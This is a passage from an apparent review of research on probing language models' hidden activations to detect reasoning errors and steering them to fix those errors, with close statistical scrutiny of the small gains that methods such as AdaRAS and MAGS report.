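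They also had each model solve a problem 12 times and kept the attempt with the lowest error score. For the 3B model, this gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. The corresponding figures for the 7B model were 70%, 72% and 75%. At least one of the 12 attempts was right for about 90% of the problems, so better selection could have scored much higher. This test doesn't involve changing any activations, so it can't show whether the signal is a cause of errors. The results fit with the weak results on attempts at the same problem, since a probe that mainly recognises hard problems is little help in choosing among solutions to the same problem.

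Prompting for a revision did no better. Telling the models to review every solution and correct any errors lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking for a revision only when the answer was wrong, which required the answer key, raised accuracy by 1 point, so even a perfect error detector would have helped little with this prompt.

The last attempt was activation patching, copying activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers chose problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, and mixed activations from a correct trace into a new run. With a half-and-half mix, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to 0%, and the 7B model's from 33% to 7%. Replacing the activations completely did less damage, lowering the 3B model's accuracy to 35% and leaving the 7B model's at 33%.

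Yuan and colleagues treat this collapse as their strongest evidence that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But patching changes the whole activation, including information about where the model is in its solution, so the collapse may only mean that activations from one trace don't fit into another.

One result from the same experiment is an exception to the paper's statement that all four interventions failed. Subtracting only the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% at both strengths the researchers tried, while the 3B model stayed at 65% or fell to 61%. The sample was probably tiny, since every accuracy in the 7B column is a multiple of one-fifteenth. The improvement may be 7 right answers out of 15 instead of 5, which is too few to show that the method works.

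### A puzzle in which a computer can label every step

Nwadike and colleagues trained their small model on ChainSearch, a number puzzle in which they could label every step exactly. The model gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. Each move adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two of the numbers and replaces them with the result. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, for example, the model can compute 10 × 50 = 500 and then 500 − 75 = 425. It writes out every move, writes BACK when it returns to an earlier set of numbers, and finishes with an expression that should equal the target.

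After any move, a program can work out whether the remaining numbers can still make the target. If only 6 and 100 are left, the possible results are 94, 106 and 600, so a target of 425 is out of reach. Every state therefore has an exact label. (One of the paper's illustrations is wrong: it presents 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for 425, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. The slip may be confined to the illustration.)

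The model has four layers and 3 million parameters, small enough for the researchers to test steering at almost every point inside it. They trained it from scratch on about 7 million exploratory traces and 808,000 solutions, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. It solved 71% of new puzzles. Early in the trace, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The early results are more surprising, because by the end the trace usually shows whether the search has reached the target.

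Nwadike and colleagues then steered with probe weights, differences of means and vectors optimised for correct answers. They focused on the attention heads, where the probe and difference-of-means directions changed least from one token to the next. For each setting, they compared answers to the same 256 puzzles with and without steering.

| Steering at attention heads | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
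|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, best result | 5 | 4 |
| Optimised vector, best result | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all heads | 3 | 7 |

No setting in this comparison fixed more than 5 answers. Choosing heads at random worked about as well as choosing those where right and wrong traces differed most, and reversing the direction made no consistent difference. Steering at more points in the trace changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The optimised vector gave a net gain of 2 correct answers in 256, or 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points, so a large benefit in that setting is unlikely. The researchers may have missed better settings, because in one sweep they tried each strength on only 16 puzzles.

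The failure of the optimised vectors seems to conflict with the large gains that Sinii and colleagues got by training vectors with reinforcement learning, but the two kinds of training reward different things. Nwadike and colleagues kept the model's original trace fixed and trained the vector to make a correct final expression more likely after it. This rewards a right answer whatever came before it, and does not directly reward a better search. The reinforcement learning rewarded complete new attempts. Some of its gains also came from better formatting and wording, which could add little in ChainSearch because 99% of the model's final expressions were already well formed.

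### Larger models and other kinds of error

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) is the most thorough test on a full-sized language model. Liu built steering vectors for failures that seemed easy to repair: wrong traces on medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. A probe distinguished these from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind.

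Liu tried 29 steering configurations, varying the layer, the strength and the way of choosing the direction, and none reliably raised accuracy on 1,273 test questions. The main configuration changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). The steering was strong enough to change 38–56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail. The code also worked, since steering along a refusal direction changed how often the model refused. Pushing every activation from incorrect towards correct, along the direction shared by all kinds of failure, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

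Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in correct traces from Gemma-2-9B-IT. They corrupted one step, cut the text off there and let the model continue. The model sometimes ignored or corrected the error and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer. A linear probe predicted which would happen with an AUROC of 0.78 at the best layer.

Over 11,556 generations, steering along a probe direction made no meaningful difference. In the main test, the 66 traces that had followed the error still ended wrong 88–97% of the time at every strength. At the highest positive strength, the rate was 90.9% with the probe direction and 89.4% with a random one. Since neither direction had much effect, the push may have been too small to show whether the probe direction is special. Steering along eight directions at once did more, stopping 14 of 57 traces (25%) from following the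 error at the strongest setting, compared with at most 5% for any single direction.

Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction in the looped model:

- the probe's weights
- the difference between the average activations of successful and unsuccessful answers
- a rescaled version of the probe direction
- the gradient of a probe's score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest
- three small trained modules: one derived from a classifier, one trained to favour the correct answer and one trained by reinforcement learning

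None of the steering methods in Kirin consistently raised the success rate. The module trained by reinforcement learning received more reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. With so few tasks, a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. Kirin also took the steering directions from older probes, not from the one that predicted success within 48 tokens.

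### Why a readable signal need not be a cause

A probe can predict errors from a signal that only correlates with them, but steering against that signal won't prevent errors unless the signal helps cause them. The model could compute such a signal without later layers ever using it. Removing the signal would then change the probe's prediction but not the model's answer.

Even a vector built from both the sign of a mistake and its cause can fail, because the cause may differ from problem to problem. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 3 after any mistake and 0 otherwise, and has no effect on the answer. The model writes "yes" if the second is positive and "no" if it is negative. The correct answer is "yes" to problem 1 and "no" to problem 2.

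| | Correct attempt | Wrong attempt | Wrong minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | (0, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, −2) |
| Problem 2 | (0, −1) | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |

The average difference is (3, 0), and a probe that reads the first number catches every error. Subtracting (3, 0) from the wrong attempts gives (0, −1) and (0, 1), which removes the signal the probe detects but leaves both answers wrong. No other fixed vector can correct both problems, because the second number must rise in one and fall in the other. Subtracting each problem's own difference would correct both.

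This would explain why steering works better for refusal or sentiment, where the desired change is nearly the same for every prompt. In the cow problem, the model needed to write 7 instead of 30, and a vector that represents "this is going wrong" contains no information about the correct number.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found such a difference between individual and shared directions. They had Llama 3.1 8B reason through each question, then asked it the same question again and told it to answer directly. They patched activations from the reasoning trace into this second run, one at a time, and noted which ones produced the correct answer. For each question, they averaged the activations that worked, subtracted half the average of those that didn't, and rotated the last activation of the direct prompt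 to point in the resulting direction.

When Mehrafarin and Konstas used a separate direction for each question, accuracy across 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, higher than the 69% the model reached by reasoning step by step. Using the average direction for a whole task left accuracy at 46%. Changing a single activation can therefore have a large effect on whether the answer is correct, but the useful change is specific to the question. The method cannot solve new problems, because building the directions requires the answer key, and the directions may partly contain the answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the prompt alone, but this brought no improvement.

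Probes do not transfer well either. Yuan and colleagues applied probes trained on MATH to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and got AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.55.

Liu's results suggest that steering may also be hard because the direction that marks a failure can overlap with directions the model needs for the task. About 88% of the direction for the apparently repairable failures was shared with the general direction separating wrong traces from right ones. Removing the failure direction from the activations corrected 131 answers but spoiled 177, a net loss of 3.6 points. Removing random directions changed accuracy by only +0.3 points on average, so the failure direction did affect the answers. The refusal direction had almost no such overlap. Liu proposes measuring the overlap before trying to steer, though two directions are too few to show how well it predicts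 whether steering will succeed.

Even a probe that detects an error perfectly may not predict whether the error will affect the final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems and tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Probes detected the planted errors with AUROCs above 0.98, but their predictions of whether the final answer would be wrong were close to chance. A model can represent a wrong number in its context and then either use it or recover from it.

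They also used the probe to trigger repairs. Asking the model to recheck its work, or having it redo the previous step, broke right answers about as often as it corrected wrong ones. A third repair sampled several versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest error score. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected 4 answers and broke none. This repair can work even if the probe's direction has no influence on the answer, because the probe only has to choose between steps the model produced normally.

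### How far the null results reach

These experiments barely test large models. Yuan and colleagues probed models with up to 72 billion parameters but steered only the 3B and 7B ones. The largest model steered in any of the studies has 9 billion parameters, and the ChainSearch results come from a model thousands of times smaller. In a larger model, the error signal might overlap either less or more with what the model needs for the task.

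Most of the tests also used one direction at a time and made the same kind of change to every activation. Liu tried one alternative, a small neural network that computes a different change for each activation. Unlike a fixed vector, it can in principle make the different corrections that different problems need. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. The result was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.025), but the network was one of many interventions tested on the same questions.

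Some researchers also report gains from changing the timing, steering only when a test indicates a problem. Liu used the probe to switch steering on and off, but found no significant improvement on 300 questions.

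## Does it help to steer only when the reasoning is going wrong?

Steering only when there are signs that the reasoning is going wrong can avoid some of the damage that fixed steering does to sound reasoning. It has also raised accuracy in several tests, but usually by only about 2 percentage points. The most striking gains in mathematics amount to three extra problems solved. The one large, clear gain was 15 points, on a task where the model only has to answer "valid" or "invalid".

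A gate checks the problem once, before the model starts writing, and determines how to steer the whole answer, if at all. A per-token trigger checks the activations throughout, so it can leave a trace alone until it goes wrong. Which of them has more evidence to use depends on when signs of failure appear, and that differs between models. Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between the error scores of right and wrong traces was widest at the first step in Qwen2.5-3B (0.41), whereas in Qwen2.5-7B it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace. A gate would probably have little evidence to use in the 7B model.

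### Gates that act once per problem

Language models, like people, tend to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried to remove this belief bias from models' judgments of syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One example is invalid but has a believable conclusion: all students read, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

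They first used an ordinary difference-of-means vector v, built from right and wrong answers. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B, no fixed steering strength did better than the unsteered model. A negative strength generally helped with valid arguments and a positive one with invalid arguments, so a fixed strength reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

Their method, K-CAST, picks the sign separately for each argument. It stores the activations from the training syllogisms, each labelled valid or invalid. Given a new syllogism, it finds the k stored activations that point in the most similar direction and takes a majority vote of their labels. With y = 1 for a "valid" vote and y = −1 for an "invalid" one, it changes the activation h to

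h′ = h − yαv

K-CAST raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on 2,400 test syllogisms from 77.8% to 92.6%. CAST, an earlier method that compares the activation with one average per class instead of with individual neighbours, reached 81.0%. Qwen2.5-3B stayed at 85.3% under K-CAST, though its accuracy depended somewhat less on whether the argument was believable.

The gain for Llama is far too large to be chance, since the standard error of each score is below 1 point. But K-CAST always steers the model, and its neighbours vote on whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model has to answer. The steering then probably makes the model more likely to give the answer that won the vote. If so, reporting the vote directly might work about as well. That would not work for mathematics problems, because their answers are not one of two labels already attached to the training examples.

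AdaRAS, from Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, applies a gate to mathematics and programming. It steers individual neurons, the single numbers inside a feed-forward network. Each neuron n gets a score:

S(n) = average activation on correct traces − average activation on incorrect traces

AdaRAS keeps only neurons whose average is positive in one group and negative in the other, then selects the 50 with the largest scores, about 0.03% of all neurons. Before the model starts writing, a small classifier uses activations from the prompt to predict whether the model will fail. If it predicts failure, AdaRAS adds αS(n) to each selected neuron at every generated token; otherwise, it does nothing. The amount added to each neuron therefore stays the same throughout an answer, and only the decision to steer depends on the problem.

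On AIME problems the classifier had an AUROC of 0.83, but it may only be detecting which problems are hard. That was a serious weakness when researchers used probes to choose among several solutions to the same problem. It matters much less for a gate, which only has to detect when the model is likely to fail. The gate cannot identify the step at which the failure will occur.

### A trigger that acts at every token

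*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (MAGS; Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) checks the model while it writes. The method works on the outputs of individual attention heads, before the model adds them to the residual stream.

To build it, they sample up to eight solutions to each training problem and compare right with wrong ones on the same problem, as for an ordinary steering vector. For each head and each problem i, they average the head's output over all tokens of each kind of solution and subtract:

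δ(i) = average output on wrong traces − average output on correct traces

They stack these differences, one row per problem, and find the k directions that account for most of their size. These directions span the head's error subspace and form the rows of a matrix B. The formula does not subtract the average difference first, so it keeps any shift that all the problems share.

During generation, let a be the head's current output and μ its average output over all correct traces. MAGS computes a proximity score:

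d = ‖B(a − μ)‖²

This measures how far the head is from its correct average within the error subspace and ignores all other directions. Each head has a threshold τ, a chosen percentile of its scores on tokens from correct traces. If d is above τ, MAGS replaces the head's output with a projection:

a′ = a − αBᵀB(a − μ)

At α = 1, the projection removes the whole deviation inside the error subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. A head that has deviated further gets a larger correction, so MAGS cannot overshoot the way a fixed vector can.

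In the earlier two-dimensional example of fixed steering, the average correct state was (1, 2) and the average incorrect state was (3, 1). With only these two averages, the error subspace is the line through them, with direction (2, −1)/√5. The drifting state (2.5, 1.2) differs from the correct average by (1.5, −0.8), so its score is (2 × 1.5 + 0.8)²/5 ≈ 2.89. The table uses α = 1 and a threshold of 1.

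| State | Before MAGS | Score | After MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting towards an error | (2.5, 1.2) | 2.89 | (0.98, 1.96) |
| Sound | (1.1, 2.1) | 0.002 | (1.1, 2.1) |
| Sound state after fixed steering | (0.1, 2.6) | 1.15 | (1.06, 2.12) |

MAGS moves the drifting state almost exactly to the correct average and leaves the sound state unchanged. It would also undo the overshoot that fixed steering caused, because the score measures distance from the correct average in both directions.

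In a real model the two groups are much harder to tell apart. Li and colleagues tested the scores on new problems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the highest score in each trace to predict whether its answer was wrong. They counted a head as informative if its AUROC was above 0.65, and only a few heads were. They argue that these heads drift at the point of the error, but a score for a whole trace can't show when the drift began. The averages behind B also include every token of a wrong trace, even those the model wrote before making any mistake.

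### What false alarms cost

A trigger that rarely fires by mistake at any single step can still disturb many sound traces, because each trace has many steps. Suppose it has a 5% chance of firing wrongly at each step of sound reasoning, independently of the other steps. The probability that it never fires during a sound 20-step trace is then 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it disturbs 64% of such traces.

MAGS checks every token, which makes the problem worse. A threshold at the 99th percentile fires on 1% of the tokens in correct traces, so a correct solution of 300 tokens would set off three false alarms per head on average. If these alarms were independent, about 95% of such solutions would contain at least one from a given head. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the false alarms probably cluster and affect fewer traces.

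How much this matters depends on how often a disturbance ruins an answer. An earlier example assumed that steering corrects 20% of the traces that would have failed and ruins 10% of those that would have succeeded. Suppose a trigger catches a share c of the failing traces and disturbs a share f of the sound ones. If accuracy without steering is p, then

change in accuracy = 0.2c(1 − p) − 0.1fp

For a model that starts at 90%, fixed steering costs 7 points. A trigger with c = 0.8 and f = 0.64 still costs about 4 points. To break even, it must disturb fewer than 18% of the sound traces, which over 20 steps means a false-alarm rate below 1% per step. (This treats one false alarm as being as harmful as steering throughout, which is pessimistic.)

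Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If scores for right and wrong traces are normally distributed with equal variance, a detector that flags 5% of right traces catches 14% of wrong ones at an AUROC of 0.65 and 75% at an AUROC of 0.95.

A trigger can also fail completely on unfamiliar text. Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, rebuilt the K-CAST gate and applied it token by token to a task about logical fallacies. It fired on 98% of tokens, so it worked almost exactly like fixed steering. The probability margin for the right option fell from 3.96 to 0.74 in Qwen3-8B and from 4.87 to 4.00 in Llama-2-7B.

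The gate's classifier separated valid from invalid reference texts fairly well. But those texts were short conclusions, and the task's tokens were different enough that the classifier flagged nearly all of them for steering. Even when Cho and Kweon took reference texts and questions from the same set of syllogisms, their best result was small. Removing a direction for believability raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 97.5% to 100%, a gain of one correct answer on 40 test questions.

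### What MAGS did to accuracy

Li and colleagues tested MAGS on mathematics and on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They compared it with two fixed steering methods. Inference-time intervention adds a fixed probe direction to selected attention heads, and angular steering rotates activations by a fixed angle. The table shows percentage accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For fixed steering, each row gives the better of the two methods' results.

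| Model | Test (problems) | No steering | Better fixed method | MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 (500) | 47.8 (42.8–51.6) | 50.6 | 53.0 (48.6–57.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K (1,319) | 86.0 (84.1–87.9) | 85.7 | 86.7 (84.8–88.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval (164) | 56.1 (49.4–64.0) | 59.1 | 60.4 (52.4–67.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP (427) | 56.2 (51.5–60.9) | 54.8 | 57.4 (52.7–62.1) |
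| Gemma-4-E4B | MATH-500 (500) | 61.4 (57.2–65.6) | 64.6 | 64.8 (60.6–69.0) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | GSM8K (1,319) | 89.9 (88.7–91.1) | 91.3 | 91.3 (89.8–92.8) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | HumanEval (164) | 56.0 (48.2–63.4) | 51.8 | 60.4 (52.4–67.7) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | MBPP (427) | 58.7 (54.3–63.5) | 55.7 | 60.4 (55.7–64.9) |

MAGS beat the unsteered model in all eight comparisons, gaining about 2 points on each model when all the problems are pooled. On Gemma's mathematics tests, it did no better than inference-time intervention. The two differed by one problem out of 500 on MATH-500 and tied on GSM8K. Its advantage over fixed steering was clearest in Gemma's programming results, where both fixed methods lowered accuracy on both tests.

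Every interval for MAGS overlaps the one for the unsteered model, but this doesn't show whether the gain is real, because comparing the intervals doesn't account for both versions of the model having attempted the same problems. A paired test does, by counting only the problems where the result changed. If steering has no real effect, each change is equally likely to be from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

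On MATH-500, MAGS raised Llama's total from 239 to 265 correct answers, so it fixed 26 more than it broke. If 60 results changed, 43 were fixes and 17 were breaks, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 1 in 1,000 experiments. If 200 changed, 113 were fixes and 87 were breaks, and the chance rises to about 8%. The scores alone don't show how many results changed, but the gain would be significant at the usual 5% level if fewer than about 175 of the 500 did.

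A paired test cannot correct for choosing the best settings on the test problems themselves, which apparently happened here. Of the six MAGS settings that Li and colleagues report for Llama on MATH-500, two scored 53.0%, the figure in their main results, and the other four scored between 49.2% and 50.2%. Someone choosing a setting in advance might therefore expect a gain closer to 2 points than 5. All six settings beat the unsteered score of 47.8%, but they are all compared with the same baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, all six gains are overstated. The fixed methods' scores on this test were also the best from their own sweeps, so the comparison between steering methods is fairer than the comparison with no steering.

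The largest model tested, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote chemical formulas in a text notation, a task with strict grammar but no written reasoning to correct. MAGS raised the share of valid formulas from 50.4% to 54.8%, while inference-time intervention raised it to 57.8%. MAGS did better on the task's other goal, making molecules that bind more strongly to a target protein.

### Three extra problems

AdaRAS's headline result is a gain of 13 points on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. Each competition has 30 problems. Dong and colleagues used 7 from one year and 8 from the other to find the neurons, which left 23 and 22 for testing. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems solved. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain the same tasks as HumanEval and MBPP, with stricter checks.

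| Test | Problems | Qwen3-1.7B | With AdaRAS | Extra solved | Extra solved, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| AIME-Extend | 150 | 71 | 79 | 8 | 12 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 424 | 432 | 8 | 6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,165 | 1,175 | 10 | 16 |
| AMC-12 | 91 | 60 | 64 | 4 | 3 |
| HumanEval | 149 | 115 | 118 | 3 | 2 |
| HumanEval+ | 149 | 104 | 109 | 5 | 4 |
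| MBPP | 378 | 260 | 273 | 13 | 11 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 220 | 229 | 9 | 2 |

A net gain of three problems is too small to be statistically significant in a paired test. Even if AdaRAS fixed three problems and broke none, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way. If it fixed four and broke one, the p-value would be 0.375. Combining the two years gives 0.03 if AdaRAS fixed six problems and broke none, but 0.07 if it fixed seven and broke one.

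Two other results from Dong and colleagues show how easily scores on so few problems change. Removing the phrase "Let's think step by step" from the prompt lowered the unsteered model's score from 11 problems to 7 for 2024 and raised it from 9 to 11 for 2025. Without the phrase, AdaRAS still solved three more problems than the unsteered model for 2024, but the same number for 2025.

The main results also come from greedy decoding, which gives only one answer per problem. When the researchers sampled four answers per problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained for reasoning, the average gain was only about 1 point in each year, or one more right answer in 92 attempts for 2024 and in 88 for 2025.

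The ten tests together are stronger evidence for AdaRAS than the AIME results. Without the two repeated sets of tasks, AdaRAS solved 52 more of 2,632 problems with the 1.7B model and 54 more with the 4B model, again about 2 points. The smaller model's gain would be significant in a paired test unless more than about 700 answers switched between right and wrong. Scores also rose on all eight separate tests, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if each score were equally likely to rise or fall.

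Tuning weakens this last argument. Dong and colleagues searched for the best steering strength between 0.1 and 0.3, and they chart the effect of strength on the AIME test problems. If they tried three strengths on each test and kept the best, then even if steering did nothing, at least one of the three steered runs would beat the unsteered run 75% of the time, and all eight tests would show a gain about 10% of the time. It isn't clear that they tuned every test this way, but choosing the strength on a separate set of problems would have removed the doubt.

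Cho and Kweon found a small gain that disappeared on a larger set of questions. They tested a way of choosing among many sampled answers to database questions. On 80 questions, it beat majority voting by 2.5 points, a margin of only two questions (p = 0.16). On 200 questions, it scored 0.25 points lower than majority voting.

### How much of the gain comes from the trigger?

An ablation removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The AdaRAS ablation results on the two AIME tests are again easiest to judge by the number of problems solved.

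| Version | AIME 2024 (of 23) | AIME 2025 (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 8 | 6 |
| Neurons chosen by probe weights, no gate | 10 | 11 |
| Neurons chosen by probe weights, with gate | 12 | 9 |
| AdaRAS without the sign filter | 12 | 10 |
| AdaRAS without the gate | 13 | 10 |
| Full AdaRAS | 14 | 12 |

With the gate, the model solves one more problem from one year and two more from the other. When Dong and colleagues added the gate to the version that chooses neurons by probe weights, it solved two more of the 2024 problems and two fewer of the 2025 problems. Across all ten tests, the gate improved that version's results on six and worsened them on four. Dong and colleagues conclude that the choice of neurons matters more than the gate. The results are consistent with this, but differences of one to three problems are too small to establish how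 much any part contributes.

None of the comparisons reported for MAGS removes only the trigger. The fixed methods also use different directions and kinds of correction, so their lower scores can't show that MAGS did better because it acted at the right moment.

A good control for a trigger is to act equally often but at random moments, and *VERS* (2026) includes this control. Its steering vector reduces a reasoning model's self-doubt, which shortens traces but lowers accuracy somewhat. To preserve useful doubts, a gate pauses the steering when a probe's output indicates that a worthwhile check may be about to start. Accuracy was 86.75% with this gate and 87.75% when the pauses started at random moments. The difference was −1.0 points (95% interval −2.7 to +0.6), so the probe's timing had no detectable benefit.

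Gating does help when steering at every token would do obvious damage. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes steering a model to say when a mathematics problem has no solution. Applied at every token, the vector also made the model give up on many problems it could have solved, so the researchers steered only at tokens where a probe's predicted probability was above 0.5. As with refusal, the desired change is the same for every problem that needs it, so the gate only has to pick out those problems.

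### Why these results look better than those for fixed steering

Model size does not explain why papers on triggered methods report gains when most tests of error directions found none. MAGS and Liu's medical experiments both used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the main AdaRAS results come from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With AdaRAS, the larger Qwen3-14B solved no additional problems from AIME 2024 and one additional problem from AIME 2025.

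The choice of direction could explain part of the difference in results. AdaRAS and MAGS change a few neurons or attention heads, whereas several of the null results come from steering the residual stream. But Nwadike and colleagues found no consistent gain from steering attention heads either. They chose their settings on validation puzzles and tested them on different ones, a separation apparently missing from the AIME and MATH-500 experiments above.

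A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a direction built from the same states will work. In one of the tasks used by Mehrafarin and Konstas, a probe predicting whether an activation would lead to the right answer did little better than guessing in Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUROC of 0.52. Directions built from the same activations still raised accuracy to 86%, above the score for step-by-step reasoning, though building them required the answer key.

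A trigger can also help in cases where no fixed vector can. In the earlier yes-or-no example, correct attempts were at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and wrong ones were at (3, −1) and (3, 1). The sign of the second number decided the answer.

MAGS can be applied to this example with an error subspace that covers both dimensions. The correct average is (0, 0), so correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones score 10. With a threshold of 5, MAGS leaves the correct attempts alone and moves the wrong ones to (0, 0), where the model favours neither answer. If the model then picks at random, it gets half of its former errors right. Without the threshold, MAGS would also move the correct attempts to (0, 0), and the model would have to guess on those too.

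Triggered steering could help even if it doesn't supply the right answer, by erasing the model's commitment to a wrong one. But it needs a detector that can distinguish reasoning that is going wrong from reasoning that isn't, and real detectors do this only weakly.

Moving activations back towards the average for correct solutions may also do little to improve the answer. Li and colleagues plot MAGS returning a head's output to the region typical of correct solutions, but the projection guarantees much of that movement. Liu's small trained neural network halved the distance between the group averages, but accuracy rose by only 2.8 points. Cho and Kweon rebuilt another trained method, which separates activations into "logic" and "content" and edits the logic part. Their version produced no significant gain in Qwen3-8B and significantly reduced the margin for the right option in Llama-2-7B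 and Mistral-7B.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. MAGS and AdaRAS each gained about 2 points, pooled over their tests. A gain of that size is within the margins of error for Liu's main configuration and for the best attention-head result from Nwadike and colleagues. In Liu's small test of triggered steering, it would have meant only 6 more correct answers. These null results make a large benefit unlikely in the settings tested, but they cannot rule out a small one.

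Detecting an effect this small takes far more problems than most of these studies used. If steering changes the result on 10% of problems and the true gain is 2 percentage points, a paired test needs about 2,000 problems to have an 80% chance of finding it. To test MAGS convincingly, researchers would need to choose its settings on separate problems and then compare three versions of the same projection: one applied only when triggered, one applied at every token, and one applied at random tokens as often as the triggered version.

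## Is it too late to act once an error has been detected?

By the time a trigger detects a wrong token, the model has already generated it. Steering can then change only later tokens, so the model has to recover with the error still in its context, which many models rarely do unprompted. Rewinding avoids this problem by having the decoder delete recent tokens and generate that stretch again. It made a large difference in the main test of steering with rewinding, but that test measured truthfulness, not reasoning. In mathematics, going back a single token can more than double the success rate, provided the right place to go back to is known.

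### What a late trigger can still change

In the earlier problem about 52 cows, the model multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It picked "30" using the activation at the previous token, and only afterward ran "30" through its layers to produce the activation that a probe on this token would read.

The earliest token that a trigger based on that reading can affect is the one after "30". The 30 stays in the text, and attention heads at later positions still draw on its unsteered activations. To reach the right answer, the model would have to write something like "no, a week has 7 days" at a point where it would normally continue multiplying. Probes on the first step can give an earlier warning, but it is weak and doesn't identify which token will be wrong.

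### The same error in the model's own text and in a user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how often models recover from an error that is already in their text. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, then let the model continue. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. The size of the gap is

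gap = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open-weight models without a separate reasoning phase, the gap averaged 64.5%, meaning the models recovered from errors in their own text only about a third as often as from the same errors in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the gap by 89.3%, to about 7%. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

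| Planted errors | In the model's answer | In the model's answer, plus "Wait" | In the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| School word problems | 18.3 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

The models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. But other models had written the planted errors, and a model has more trouble correcting its own. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and not corrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may be unable to recognise the rest wherever they appear.

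Models trained to reason at length had little or no gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, correctly answered 91.6% of the school problems when the error was in its own text and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since ordinary instruction data contains almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake partway through.

### Steering at the last token of an error

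Steering can still help at this late stage. For each planted error, Tsui recorded the activation at its last token in both settings and averaged the differences:

d = average of (activation with the error in the model's answer − activation with the error in the user's message)

Subtracting a multiple of d at that one token, at layer 13, moves the model towards the state it is in when it reads a user's mistake. At strength 3, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the trivial questions from 13.6% to 48.6%. Strength 5 overshot, and accuracy fell to 27.3%. The model also sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to someone else's message.

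On the school problems, steering at strength 5 raised the same model's accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random direction of the same size gave only 2.8%. The effect is much clearer than most researchers found when they steered against a probe's error direction. One likely reason is that, as with refusal, every problem needs the same change, because the model has to treat the text as open to correction and can then work out the correction itself.

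The word "Wait" still worked better than steering. On the harder mathematics, the best steering strength raised Llama's accuracy from 2.0% to 13.4%, while "Wait" raised it to 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 14.1% with neither, 26.6% with steering and 44.2% with "Wait". Tsui also knew exactly where each planted error ended, whereas a detector would have to find that point.

### Deleting the last ten tokens

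*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) combines a per-token trigger with rewinding in a method called Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB). They built it using answers labelled as truthful or untruthful from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

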